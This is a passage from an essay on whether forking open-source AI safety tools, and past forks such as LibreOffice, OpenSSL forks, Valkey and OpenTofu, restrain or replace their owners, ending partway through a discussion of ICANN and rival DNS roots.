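| Layer | Does an open licence cover it? | Harness | Monitor | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
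| Code | Yes, once published | Most of the tool | Most of the tool, apart from each platform's rules | A small part of the tool |
| Weights | Only if the owner releases them | None, unless a model grades the replies | Often none | Essential |
| Data and annotation rules | Only if the owner releases them | Test questions, often from someone else | Rules and records of past abuse, often private | Needed to rebuild or explain the model |
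| Name | No | Important for comparing scores | Minor | Important if researchers cite its scores |
| Hosting and registry | No | Light, since users run it themselves | Heavy, since it must run day and night | Moderate, since each check needs computing power |
| Maintainers | No | Programmers | Programmers and abuse analysts | Machine-learning engineers and annotators |
| Money | No | Modest, apart from the cost of test runs | High and continuous | High whenever it needs retraining |
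| Access to tested models | No | Essential | Not needed, but it needs the platform's data | Not needed |

The harness is usually the easiest to fork, because it is mostly ordinary code that users run on their own machines. A monitor's code is no harder to copy, but a new operator has to keep it running and write rules that suit its own platform. A classifier's value lies in weights and data that the owner may never have published. But a small classifier with open weights could remain usable longer than a harness that relies on a closed model to grade its tests.

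### Weights without data, and data without weights

Suppose the pharmacy company's classifier has openly licensed weights but secret training data, and the lab that made it releases a new version that goes easier on the lab's own chatbot. The pharmacy company can keep the old version, which nobody can switch off, and train it further on its own examples. That lets the company do without the lab for a while. But customers will invent new ways to ask for drugs, and the company will have to patch the model without seeing the original training data. If the patches stop working, it will have to collect and label a new set of examples and train a replacement.

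Some newer classifiers, such as Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, can take a written policy along with the message. Someone who dislikes the owner's definition of a drug request can write another without retraining the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues caution that this gives control of the definition to whoever writes the policy, and that people track changes to these policies no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked changes to Perspective.

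Unitary, a content-moderation company, built Detoxify with Jigsaw's data but without its model weights. Jigsaw did not release the model behind Perspective, but it ran three public competitions to build better toxicity classifiers and released more than a million labelled comments for them. Unitary's staff noticed that no entrant had published a trained model. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, they explain that they borrowed ideas from the best entries, trained one model for each competition and released the models with the training code.

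Detoxify scored 98.64 on the first competition's test, close to the 98.86 of the winning entry, which combined several models. On this scale, 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 means the model ranks every toxic comment above every harmless one. The gap was wider in the multilingual competition, where Detoxify scored 92.11 and the winner scored 95.36.

Unitary adopted Jigsaw's idea of toxicity along with its data. Hanu's model card, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, reproduces the wording that Jigsaw's annotators worked from. A model trained on their labels learns, crudely, to predict the labels they would have given. Unitary found that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7% for toxicity, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid".

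To change the definition, Unitary would have to label the comments again, which would take ten million judgements at ten readers for each of a million comments. Unitary's *Detoxify* (2020) lists no new model since October 2021, and the tool handles seven languages, while Perspective handled 18. Users who follow the retraining instructions download the comments from Kaggle, a competition site that Google owns, so Google could still make retraining harder.

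Detoxify is a successful fork for users who worried that Google would silently change the model, since their copy stays the same until they replace it, but not for users who objected to Google's definition of toxicity, which they still get from the new supplier.

### Data that nobody may publish

Suppose several pharmacy chains run the same open-source monitor and share a list of people who have tried to get drugs by fraud. The list contains names, addresses and clues about people's health, so privacy law would probably forbid publishing it. Anyone could fork the monitor's software, but the fork would not include the list.

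The POSI Adopters ask for open data only as far as privacy, data protection and security permit, and they want a written policy on what happens to private data if another organisation takes over. Bilder's example of a security limit is a database that could reveal the migration patterns of endangered species. Bilder would be stricter about transfers and forbid the old organisation to hand private data to the new one. Each participant would instead get a free and easy way to export its own information and take it elsewhere.

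Under Bilder's rule, each pharmacy chain would retrieve its own entries and give them to the fork's steward, if the law allowed. This would work well if most chains moved together, but a chain that left alone would start with only the fraudsters it had caught itself. A direct transfer would avoid the gaps but hand sensitive records to an organisation that the people on the list had never dealt with. In either case the chains would have to agree on the procedure before they fell out with the original steward, because the software licence doesn't provide one.

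In most countries it is a crime for almost anyone to possess images of child sexual abuse, so most outsiders could not lawfully rebuild a classifier that must be trained on such images.

### A fork with nothing to test

In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It relied on terms, quoted in TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, that forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service". OpenAI replied that it had been comparing Claude with its own models, which is what people use a harness for. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that the comparisons covered coding, writing, and responses to prompts about self-harm and defamation. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

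That exception would protect most users of a forked harness, but it depends on the lab's goodwill and interpretation. OpenAI invited Apollo Research, among other outside groups, to assess its models from the inside. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo complained OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI calls a mischaracterisation. Tan and colleagues add that labs can monitor outside evaluators and revoke their access, and that evaluators often can't verify which version of a model they are testing. However, Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, finds that both OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outsiders.

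Governments can also block access. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models offline after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In September, the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the UK AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). For the second time in a month, Anthropic declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The administration dropped its request in October, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The institute created Inspect and controls every release of it, but that did not help it get the models.

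A lab that owns both a popular harness and a closed model could defeat a fork by leaving the harness under an open licence but denying its model to anyone who used another version. Users would still have a legal copy of the harness, but they couldn't use it to test the model they most wanted to check. To prevent this, the lab would have to promise access on equal terms whichever harness the tester uses. The promise would have to be in the model's terms of use, because the harness's licence can't guarantee access to the model.

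### When a closed lab takes open work

Labs can also copy volunteers' tools, and a permissive licence lets the labs keep their improvements secret. Tan and colleagues call this "closed-source co-optation". Volunteers contribute tests, tools and datasets believing they are building something shared, but much of the benefit goes to companies that publish little in return. The original remains available, so nobody loses anything at first. But if the closed version gets so far ahead that users and contributors move to it, outsiders can fork only the old one.

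Tan and colleagues also describe a form of appropriation that doesn't involve copying code. Many open-source developers now work with AI agents such as Claude Code. Subscribing to an AI lab's own agent is several times cheaper than using the same model through an open alternative, so developers have a strong reason to choose it. The agent can then record their corrections and which suggestions they accept or reject as potential training material. A volunteer who writes a safety test this way may be showing it to one of the companies it is meant to check, even if the finished test has a copyleft licence.

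Copyleft would let rivals fork a lab's improved version of a harness, but only if the lab distributed it or, under the Affero GPL, offered it as an online service.

Copyleft may even strengthen an owner's position. Fontana describes dual licensing, in which a company that holds the whole copyright releases a program under copyleft and also sells a proprietary version. To do this with other people's contributions, the company makes contributors sign over extra rights. A lab with such an arrangement could build a closed product on the community's work while its competitors could not. Copyleft is therefore a better safeguard when the copyright belongs to many contributors or to a neutral body.

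The usual objection to copyleft is that it puts people off. OpenUK credits open source, and the MIT licence in particular, with the wide collaboration around Inspect, which has had more than 240 contributors. Eve generally likes share-alike terms (copyleft's equivalent for data) but counts them among the conditions that can limit who can revive a project. *License Laundering with a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the maintainer of chardet, a Python program that detects a text file's encoding, wanted a more permissive licence so that Python's standard library could include it. These examples show that copyleft deters some users, but not how many. WordPress and the Linux kernel are both copyleft, and both have many users.

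Chardet's maintainer had an AI model rewrite the program so that he could release it under a permissive licence. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes the long argument that followed about whether a rewrite can remove copyleft terms against the original author's wishes. In a defence reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the maintainer said he began with an empty folder, told Claude not to base anything on copyleft code, and reviewed the result himself. Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the licence in question, saw no basis for requiring the rewritten program to keep that licence (quoted in Willison, 2026). If courts agree, a lab that dislikes a harness's copyleft terms could have its own model write a substitute.

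A permissive licence is probably still the better choice for a harness. A harness's scores are most useful when many labs report them, and the engineers most likely to notice a biased default work for competitors whose lawyers must approve the licence before they can use the harness.

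## When a fork restrains or replaces an owner: LibreOffice, OpenSSL and licence changes

Users who could copy a tool and keep it working may still prefer to stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a failing organisation "exit" and complaining in order to change it "voice". An owner who loses users learns that something is wrong, but not what. Users can explain the problem by complaining, but this takes effort and the owner can easily ignore it.

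Complaints have more force when the people making them could leave. If the pharmacy company objects to a default setting in Larch's harness and has nowhere else to go, Larch can ignore the objection, but it has a reason to change the setting if the company and forty others could be running a fork by spring. Scott Peterson, on the legal team at the software company Red Hat, thinks this is why open-source projects manage with so few formal rules. In *Governance without rules*, he contrasts them with the committees that write industry standards. A standard's adoption can depend on the credibility of the body that publishes it, so unhappy members usually can't take the work elsewhere, and the committee needs detailed procedures to protect them. In this respect, a widely cited benchmark is probably more like a standard than like ordinary software.

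An easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about service switched to road transport, so the railways lost the people most likely to force an improvement. Something similar could happen to a harness. The engineers best at spotting a biased default are also those who could most easily run a fork. If they all left, the original's remaining users would be companies like the pharmacy chain, which might never notice the bias.

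Sometimes an owner gives up power without anyone forking the project. Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, studied the written constitutions of 637 projects. They note that most open-source projects start under a single leader who is not formally accountable to anyone, but that Debian, Django and Python all moved to shared or elected leadership. Founders step back for many reasons, including exhaustion, so fear of a fork does not explain all such changes.

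### When a fork is worth the cost

A simple model shows when users would gain from leaving. The numbers are invented. Let *h* be each user's yearly loss from the owner's conduct and *s* the yearly cost of switching, with any one-off cost of moving spread over several years. Let *F* be the yearly cost of maintaining the fork and *N* the number of users who share it. The fork pays when

*h* > *s* + *F*/*N*

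Suppose maintaining a fork of Larch's harness costs $2 million a year, and switching costs each user $10,000 a year. If 500 users move, each pays $4,000 a year towards upkeep, so the fork is worthwhile once staying with Larch costs each user more than $14,000 a year. If only 20 users move, each pays $100,000 and the threshold rises to $110,000. Larch could therefore treat 20 users far worse than 500 before they had reason to leave, although the licence gives both groups the same rights.

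The model assumes that users know how much they are losing. If they notice only a quarter of the loss, 500 users won't move until the true loss exceeds $56,000, because only then does the part they notice exceed $14,000. A biased test is especially likely to cause losses that users don't notice. For example, a company that bought a slightly worse chatbot because the test used a shortened reply limit may never find out.

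Users also have to agree on who pays. If each of the 500 loses $50,000 a year, a fork would save them $18 million a year together, after all costs. But anyone can use an openly licensed fork for free, so each user would rather someone else paid. A company that covered the whole $2 million would spend fifty times what it gained, and one that offered its $4,000 share couldn't be sure the other 499 would do the same.

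This is less of a problem when one user has much more at stake than the others. A company that loses $5 million a year might pay for the whole fork even if others used it for free. It would also tend to build the fork around its own needs.

A fork's early days are the hardest, because *N* is close to zero. In *Do financial incentives increase the threat of forks?*, Asparouhova quotes the programmer Andrey Petrov as saying that a fork "starts from a stationary position" while the original already has momentum. Petrov adds that anyone who seriously competes with the original is signing up for "a lifetime of thankless maintenance work". Asparouhova still considers the right to fork critical as an implied threat. An owner presumably takes that threat more seriously if its users could find someone to maintain a fork.

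### LibreOffice

OpenOffice.org was a free alternative to Microsoft Office. Sun Microsystems founded the project and was its main sponsor for ten years. Sun required contributors to share the copyright in their code with it, which some of them resented. The software company Novell led a modified version called Go-oo, which included changes Sun had not accepted. When Oracle bought Sun in January 2010, it acquired the OpenOffice name and copyright, and many of the main developers became its employees. That summer Oracle stopped the open development of OpenSolaris, another of Sun's projects, so OpenOffice's volunteers had some reason to worry about their own project.

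On 28 September 2010, leading volunteers announced an independent body to continue the work. The Document Foundation (2010) said its founders included several project leads and key members of the Community Council, which helped govern OpenOffice. They invited Oracle to join them and to donate the brand, and would call their version LibreOffice until Oracle decided. Sophie Gautier, who had led the French-language project, said the move freed the software from the commercial interests of a single company. The founders did not accuse Oracle of any particular abuse in the announcement, so they were leaving Oracle's control more than objecting to how Oracle had used it.

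Google, Red Hat, Novell and Canonical supported the new foundation. Canonical publishes Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and its founder promised to include LibreOffice in future releases. Ubuntu users would then get the fork without doing anything, so their switching cost, in the model's terms, was close to zero.

The volunteers still had less than they needed. eWeek's *OpenOffice.org Launches LibreOffice Suite to Break Free of Oracle* reported that many key OpenOffice developers were Oracle employees. It also warned that parts of the program relied on Java, which Oracle owned and might sue over. But according to Linux Magazine's *LibreOffice*, the first test version was basically Go-oo under a new name, so the volunteers started with Sun's code plus years of changes that developers had made outside Sun's control.

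Oracle did not join the Document Foundation or give up the OpenOffice brand. In October 2010 the chair of the Community Council, an Oracle employee, asked the foundation's members to leave the council, citing a conflict of interest. About 30 contributors, many of them from the German-language project, resigned from OpenOffice soon afterwards. The foundation needed €50,000 in capital to register in Germany, and donors gave it in about a week. By its second anniversary it was a legal entity in Berlin with a board elected by its members (Vignoli, 2012, *The Document Foundation celebrates its second anniversary*). People earned membership by contributing, so Oracle could not have bought control of the board.

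In April 2011, less than seven months after the split, Oracle announced that it would stop selling a commercial version of OpenOffice. The volunteers had asked for the name, but in June Oracle gave it and the code to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects.

Oracle's choice also affected which project could use the other's work. Apache publishes its software under a permissive licence, while LibreOffice uses copyleft licences. LibreOffice's developers could therefore add Apache OpenOffice's improvements to their own, but Apache's rules prevented OpenOffice from copying LibreOffice's.

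LibreOffice is now the much more active project. *LibreOffice project and community recap* (Saunders, 2026) reports that 297 developers made 11,676 changes to its code in the year to September 2026, and that people downloaded version 26.8 more than 9.4 million times in its first eight weeks. Of that version's 206 contributors, 155 were volunteers, according to *LibreOffice 26.8 brings professional typography, deeper support for the world's writing systems* (Vignoli, 2026). In November the foundation received more than 1,000 donations in one day, which Saunders describes as a record. These figures come from the foundation, though outsiders can check the numbers of developers and changes against the public code.

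Apache OpenOffice is still maintained, mostly through fixes to version 4.1, which first appeared in 2014. Version 4.1.17 fixed 13 security flaws, one of them critical, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *В Apache OpenOffice 4.1.17 устранены уязвимости, допускающие выполнение кода* (2026). OpenOffice and LibreOffice still share old code and therefore some flaws. In October 2026 the Document Foundation disclosed six flaws it had already fixed in LibreOffice, and it had fixed the shared ones before OpenOffice did, according to the Japanese software site 窓の杜's *「LibreOffice」で6件の脆弱性修正、「Apache OpenOffice」共通の問題にも先んじて対処* (2026).

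Many people kept choosing OpenOffice over LibreOffice because of its name. Apache OpenOffice passed 300 million downloads in 2020, counted from its first Apache release in 2012. That October the Document Foundation published an open letter asking Apache to tell OpenOffice users that LibreOffice existed. The developers, funding and Linux distributors had moved to LibreOffice years earlier, but many ordinary users had not, perhaps because nobody had told them about it.

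LibreOffice is good evidence that a fork can replace an owner, but weaker evidence that a fork can restrain one. Oracle made most of its money from databases and had little to lose by dropping its free office suite, so it might have done so even without the fork. A lab that uses its harness to sell its own models would have more reason to keep control of it.

### OpenSSL

OpenSSL's troubles came from neglect. It is a code library that other programs use to encrypt traffic on a large share of the internet. Its owners had no competing product to favour and gained nothing from its faults. Other companies relied on it heavily but paid almost nothing for its upkeep.

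In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL feature that lets two computers check that their connection is still open. One computer sends a short text and states its length, and the other sends the same text back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was true. An attacker could send the four letters "bird", claim to have sent 64,000, and receive "bird" followed by nearly 64,000 characters of whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include customers' passwords or the server's secret encryption key. The attacker could repeat this as often as they liked without leaving a trace in ordinary logs.

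The flaw had been in public code for about two years. A volunteer wrote the feature, and a core developer reviewed it without noticing the mistake. Around half a million trusted websites were vulnerable when the news broke. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL, said it received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also earned money from consulting, but only one person worked on the software full time.

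Developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, started a fork called LibreSSL within weeks. They complained that OpenSSL handled memory in a way that defeated their system's protections, and that bug reports had gone unanswered for years. In the first week they deleted about 90,000 lines of code, much of it for computers that hardly anyone still used. OpenBSD adopted LibreSSL as its standard encryption library later that year.

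Google announced a second fork, BoringSSL, in June 2014. It had been maintaining more than 70 of its own changes to OpenSSL and found it increasingly hard to reapply them to each new release. BoringSSL now handles encryption in Chrome and Android. Google publishes the code but advises outsiders not to depend on it, because it changes the library whenever its own products require and doesn't promise that other people's programs will keep working. This behaviour is consistent with the model for a very large user. Google could maintain the fork alone, so it didn't need to attract other users.

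The two forks exchanged code, and Google relicensed some of its earlier contributions to OpenSSL at LibreSSL's request. But no licence could guarantee that a fork's developers would hear about flaws in the original before they were made public. When OpenSSL announced another batch of serious flaws in June 2014, some also affected LibreSSL. OpenSSL had privately warned several other organisations beforehand, and OpenBSD's developers complained that it had not warned them. The developers of a forked classifier or monitor could be in the same position if the original's steward learned of a new attack and told only its own users.

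The companies that used OpenSSL paid to repair it. In April 2014 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, set up a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen large technology companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. The companies were probably responding to the Heartbleed flaw rather than to the forks, because the flaw showed them all at once how much they stood to lose. They announced the fund two weeks after Heartbleed and about two days after LibreSSL became public, so they must have been planning it before LibreSSL appeared.

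OpenSSL recovered and most of its users stayed. The fund had settled who would pay for it, at least for a few years, and users no longer had much reason to switch to LibreSSL. Thousands of programs call OpenSSL's functions, so when OpenSSL changed those functions, LibreSSL had to copy the changes or stop working with the programs. Alpine Linux, which had adopted LibreSSL in 2016, returned to OpenSSL in 2019, and Void Linux returned in 2021. Python also dropped support for LibreSSL in 2021. LibreSSL is still OpenBSD's library, and Apple includes it in macOS.

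OpenSSL moved to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with version 3.0 in 2021. In 2024 the project divided its leadership between a foundation for non-commercial users and a corporation for commercial ones, each with an advisory committee that users help to elect. HAProxy's developers, whose program directs traffic on busy websites, reported in 2025 that OpenSSL 3 was much slower than its predecessor under heavy load. They recommended AWS-LC, which Amazon built from BoringSSL and OpenSSL code and maintains for itself and its customers. The right to fork was still useful to them eleven years after Heartbleed, although they had taken no part in the original split.

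OpenSSL's history suggests that forking is a poor remedy for neglected safety tools. Users of a captured tool need a different team because the existing one, though working, has the wrong incentives. But when a tool is neglected, it has hardly any team, and a fork spreads the few willing developers even more thinly unless it brings its own, as OpenBSD and Google did. Paying the original maintainers is usually cheaper. ROOST, which lacks full-time engineers, would probably gain more from a grant than from a competitor.

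### Forks after a change of licence

The most useful recent evidence comes from companies that withdrew an open licence from software they owned, because it is clear what their users lost and when. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counts about 18 projects whose owners had done this since 2018. They usually did it because they paid for most of the development while large cloud companies sold the same software, and the owners' investors wanted a better return.

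A company can change the licence for future versions only if it controls the project and holds the necessary rights in the contributors' code. It can't withdraw the old licence from versions it has already released. That let Amazon start OpenSearch from Elasticsearch 7.10.2, the last version under the old licence, and Valkey's developers start from Redis 7.2.4.

Foster compared three such pairs and counted who had written the code. The pairs involved Elasticsearch, which searches large collections of text; Terraform, which sets up servers and networks from a written description; and Redis, which stores data that a program needs to fetch quickly.

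| Original and fork | Licence change | Who forked it | Who worked on the fork | Owner's later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | February 2021 | Amazon, after about two months | Mostly Amazon staff, who added at least 80% of new lines in the first year | Added an open licence in August 2024 |
| Terraform and OpenTofu | August 2023 | A group of companies, after 15 days | 31 people at 11 organisations in the first year, none of whom had worked on Terraform | Kept the new licence through its sale to IBM in 2025 |
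| Redis and Valkey | March 2024 | Former Redis contributors, after 8 days | 29 people at 10 companies in the first six months, 18 of whom had worked on Redis | Added an open licence in May 2025 |

Terraform's users first published a manifesto asking its owner, HashiCorp, to restore the open licence. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had signed it by the time of the fork, but HashiCorp did not change its mind. The manifesto's supporters then had to find people to develop the fork, OpenTofu, and immediately faced a free-rider problem. Foster found that staff at one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the new code in OpenTofu's first year. Three companies together contributed about 80%. Even so, OpenTofu managed without anyone who had contributed to Terraform, which suggests that a fork can survive without the original's developers if a few companies pay for replacements.

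Redis lost the most from its decision. In the year before the change, a dozen regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the changes to its code, while Redis's own regular contributors made 28%. Foster found no outsider who made five or more changes in the six months after it. Most of those who left had moved to Valkey. This is the drain Hirschman described, and it was severe because these people were used to working together and had employers willing to pay them. Elastic and HashiCorp employed nearly all the people who developed their software and lost hardly any of them.

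Two of the three owners partly reversed course. Elastic added the option of the Affero GPL, a copyleft licence that also covers online services, in August 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025. Neither company restored the permissive licence it had withdrawn.

Both companies gave reasons for their reversals other than pressure from the forks. Elastic's founder said that Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork and that the confusion in the market had mostly passed. Redis's chief executive said that the change had achieved its aim, since the big cloud companies now maintained their own version, but conceded that it had damaged relations with the community. Both companies had an interest in presenting a retreat as a success. Their account is still plausible for Elastic, which waited three and a half years to reverse. The evidence that a fork restrained the owner is stronger for Redis,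 which reversed within 14 months of losing all its regular outside contributors.

Foster also cites an analysis by the firm RedMonk that found no sign that changing licences had improved the owners' financial results. If that is right, the owners angered their users for little benefit, and other companies may now be more careful. In *The Shifting Power Dynamics in Open Source* (2025), Foster writes that the forks have taken some usage from the originals. Foster thinks it is too early to tell which projects will succeed.

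Redis promised in 2018 that its core software would always remain under the same licence, but changed the licence less than six years later. OpenAI has made a similar pledge to keep Promptfoo open. If OpenAI broke it, users would keep the versions they already have, but they would have to maintain them or find somebody who will.

These cases probably make forking look easier than it would be for a captured safety tool. A licence change is public, so users can find out the same day, while a biased default may go unnoticed for years. The companies that forked also had products to protect, whereas hardly anyone earns comparable money from running an evaluation harness. Amazon was already selling Elasticsearch as a service, and the firms behind OpenTofu sold services built around Terraform.

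A rival lab would gain the most from forking a biased harness. It could easily pay for the fork, but it would then control the replacement and have its own models to promote. OpenSearch had a similar weakness while Amazon owned it. Amazon's regular contributors still added 63% of the new lines in the year before Amazon transferred the project to the Linux Foundation in September 2024. OpenTofu and Valkey belonged to the Linux Foundation from the start and drew on a wider range of organisations. Labs that wanted to jointly replace Larch's harness would do well to agree on a neutral owner before writing any code.

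### How often forks survive

Famous forks are a poor guide to typical forks because people remember the successes. In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) tried to find every significant fork in the history of free software. They searched the English Wikipedia for "software fork" in August 2011, read some 1,500 pages, and found 220 forks. For each one, they looked up the date, the reason, and whether the original project and the fork were still active.

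They report outcomes for 218 of the forks. In 95 cases (44%), both projects were still active. Only the fork survived in 65 cases (30%), only the original in 30 (14%), and neither in 19 (9%). Seven forks had merged back into the original, and two had some other outcome. David Wheeler, who writes about open source, had guessed that most forks die, but most of the forks in this sample survived.

Forks of healthy projects, however, seldom outlived the original. In 44 of the 65 cases where only the fork survived, developers had started it because the original was ending or seemed likely to end, so there was no active owner to displace. Of the other 174 forks, 21 (12%) outlived the original, 30 (17%) were outlived by it, and 95 (55%) were still active alongside it. Users more often ended up with two projects to choose from, which may be enough to restrain an owner even if the fork doesn't replace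 them.

Only 29 of these forks were mainly attempts to escape leaders who ignored the community, the category that includes LibreOffice. Technical disagreements were the main reason for 60. Robles and González-Barahona found the categories hard to separate, because a quarrel about a feature was often also about who decides. They do not give survival rates by reason for forking, so their figures do not show how forks against a captured owner usually fare.

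The sample is also biased towards success. A fork that three people started and abandoned within a month is unlikely to be in Wikipedia. Robles and González-Barahona counted a project as discontinued only if it had shown no activity since mid-2010, so forks from 2010 and 2011 had barely had time to fail. LibreOffice was less than a year old when they drew up the list. A project also needs very little development to count as active. Apache OpenOffice would still qualify today because of its security updates.

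*Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) started with GitHub projects that had failed and looked for forks that had carried them on. Most of the failed projects had plenty of copies, since anyone can make one with a click, but hardly any of the copies had attracted a following. One exception was a fork of an audio player, which had 1,080 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. These results differ greatly from those of the Wikipedia study, in large part because that study started with forks that somebody had thought worth writing about, while this one included every copy of a failed project.

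The number of forks therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as one. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, identified 15,306 lasting forks on GitHub, about seventy times as many as the Wikipedia search had found. They reported that many of these began as personal copies and drifted apart from the original without anyone planning a split. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) warns that GitHub's own records miss forks made without pressing its fork button, so even this count leaves some out.

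None of these studies could count owners who gave way before anyone forked, so they may understate the effect of the threat of a fork. They also leave out users who put up with a bad owner because forking would have taken too much money or work.

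## ICANN and infrastructure that can be copied but not replaced

People could switch from OpenOffice to LibreOffice one at a time because users of the two programs can exchange documents. But some shared resources work only if everybody uses the same one. The clearest example is the DNS root zone, the list at the top of the internet's naming system. It is far easier to copy than an office suite, but nobody has managed to replace the official version, so the people who depend on it have had to find other ways to restrain ICANN, which manages it.

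### The root of the domain name system

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names into those addresses. When someone types a charity's .org domain name into a browser, the browser sends the name to a resolver, a program that the user's internet provider usually runs. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it queries a root server to find which computers handle .org. It then queries one of those computers for the charity's numerical address and returns it to the browser.

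The root servers all work from the root zone file, a public list of every top-level domain, such as .org, .com or .de, with the addresses of the computers that handle each one. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit created in 1998, coordinates what goes into the file. It also signs contracts with registries, the organisations that each run a top-level domain and keep the master list of names under it.

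Anyone can download the root zone file, add a line and run a server that gives out the new version. Before 2016, a research project called Yeti-DNS planned to do almost this. It would take ICANN's file, strip off the digital signature that proves where the file came from, and sign it again with its own key. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, quoted Paul Vixie, one of Yeti's leaders, as calling it "a precise blueprint" for building an alternative root.

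A copy of the root zone file has no effect until resolvers use it. ICANN has power because nearly all resolvers use its version, often because their software comes with the addresses of the official root servers. *Competing DNS Roots* (Mueller 2001) explains that whoever controls the file decides who runs each top-level domain. If running a domain is valuable, the controller can attach conditions to it, including rules about who may register which names.

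### The case for a single root

In May 2000, the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of engineers that advises on the internet's design, set out the case for having only one root in its *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root*, usually known as RFC 2826. The comment starts from the idea that a name has to mean the same thing to everyone. People pass names on in links, emails and print without knowing which resolver the reader will use. If there were several public roots, two people who clicked on the same link could end up at different websites.

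The system also has no way to handle conflicts between roots. A resolver looking up a name accepts the first matching answer as correct. It can't detect that another root gives a different answer, let alone offer the user a choice. The engineers thought any future method of settling conflicts would need rules that everyone had agreed on in advance. For example, one authority could assign all names with an odd number of letters and another all names with an even number. But both would then be following a single set of rules, so in effect there would still be one root.

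Their last argument concerns how resolvers find the root. A resolver finds every other part of the system by asking the level above it, but nothing is above the root, so somebody has to enter the root servers' addresses separately. Those entries never expire, and in 2000 many were years out of date. A resolver with a mixture of old and new addresses could not tell which servers were real if their answers conflicted. This makes it very hard to withdraw trust from a malicious root server, and any move to a new root would be slow and messy.

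The board concluded that more than one public root was "not technically feasible". But it also observed that every full resolver in effect chooses which root servers to trust. This suggests the obstacle is the need for agreement more than the technology.

### Mueller's case for rival roots

Mueller took up this point the following year. Rival roots were plainly feasible, since several were already running on the same software as ICANN's and any internet provider could use them. He thought engineers had no special authority to decide whether they were worth the trouble, which was a question of economics and policy.

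He argued that network effects were the only real barrier to a rival. He cites an estimate that 0.3% of the world's name servers used alternative roots in mid-2000. If customers were spread evenly across name servers, about 997 of every 1,000 people could not have reached a shop through a name in one of those roots. Few shops would buy such a name, and few internet providers would support a root with so few names. In earlier contests, such as those over railway gauges and telephone networks, either everyone converged on one system or somebody found a way to connect the separate ones.

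Mueller distinguished three types of competition between roots:

- **Type 1:** The two roots recognise each other's top-level domains and keep identical lists. Every name works for everyone.
- **Type 2:** The rival copies ICANN's whole list and adds top-level domains of its own. Its users can reach every name, but ICANN's users can't reach the additions.
- **Type 3:** The two roots assign the same top-level domain to different organisations. The same name can then lead to different places.

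Mueller argued that the warnings about chaos applied only to Type 3, while the serious rivals of the time were all Type 2. The largest was New.net, a venture-backed company that launched 20 new top-level domains in spring 2001. People could reach them by adding software to their browser or by using an internet provider that had a deal with New.net.

One of New.net's domains was .hola. Suppose a bakery bought pan.hola from New.net, and ICANN later gave .hola to a different registry, which sold pan.hola to a travel agency. The table shows where a customer who typed in the name would end up.

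| | Customer who uses New.net's root | Customer who uses ICANN's root |
|---|---|---|
| Before ICANN assigns .hola | The bakery | An error message |
| After ICANN assigns .hola | The bakery | The travel agency |

Before the change, ICANN's users at least know that something has gone wrong, but afterwards an order they email to the bakery may go to the travel agency. Most people use ICANN's root, so the bakery would probably have to give up the name and lose whatever it had spent on signs and advertising. Mueller pointed out that ICANN would have created this conflict, since New.net had used .hola first. He thought it would raise a serious question of competition policy if a dominant root did this to drive out a rival.

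ICANN had already faced two such conflicts in November 2000, when it approved its first seven new top-level domains. A group of companies wanted .web, which a small firm called Image Online Design was already running in an alternative root. Vint Cerf, an ICANN board member, objected that the firm had a prior claim. The board narrowly agreed with him and gave the group .info instead. At the same meeting it gave .biz to a joint venture, although Leah Gallegos was already running a .biz in an alternative root. Three months later, she told the US Congress that ICANN was driving her out of business.

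Mueller blamed the rivals' existence on ICANN's reluctance to add top-level domains. ICANN had charged applicants a non-refundable $50,000 each, and 43 organisations had asked for nearly 300 names. Seven succeeded, and Mueller thought almost all the winners had close ties to ICANN or to the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports internet standards. He concluded that people should be free to run rival roots as "a healthy outlet for inefficiency or abuses of power". Network effects favoured ICANN so heavily that a rival could become a real threat only if ICANN did something seriously wrong.

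Mueller acknowledged an awkward consequence of the argument. If ICANN recognised its rivals, as in Type 1, a company that disliked ICANN's rules could get its top-level domain from somebody else. ICANN can impose rules on registries only because they have nowhere else to go, and whether that is good depends on what one thinks of the rules.

### What became of the rivals

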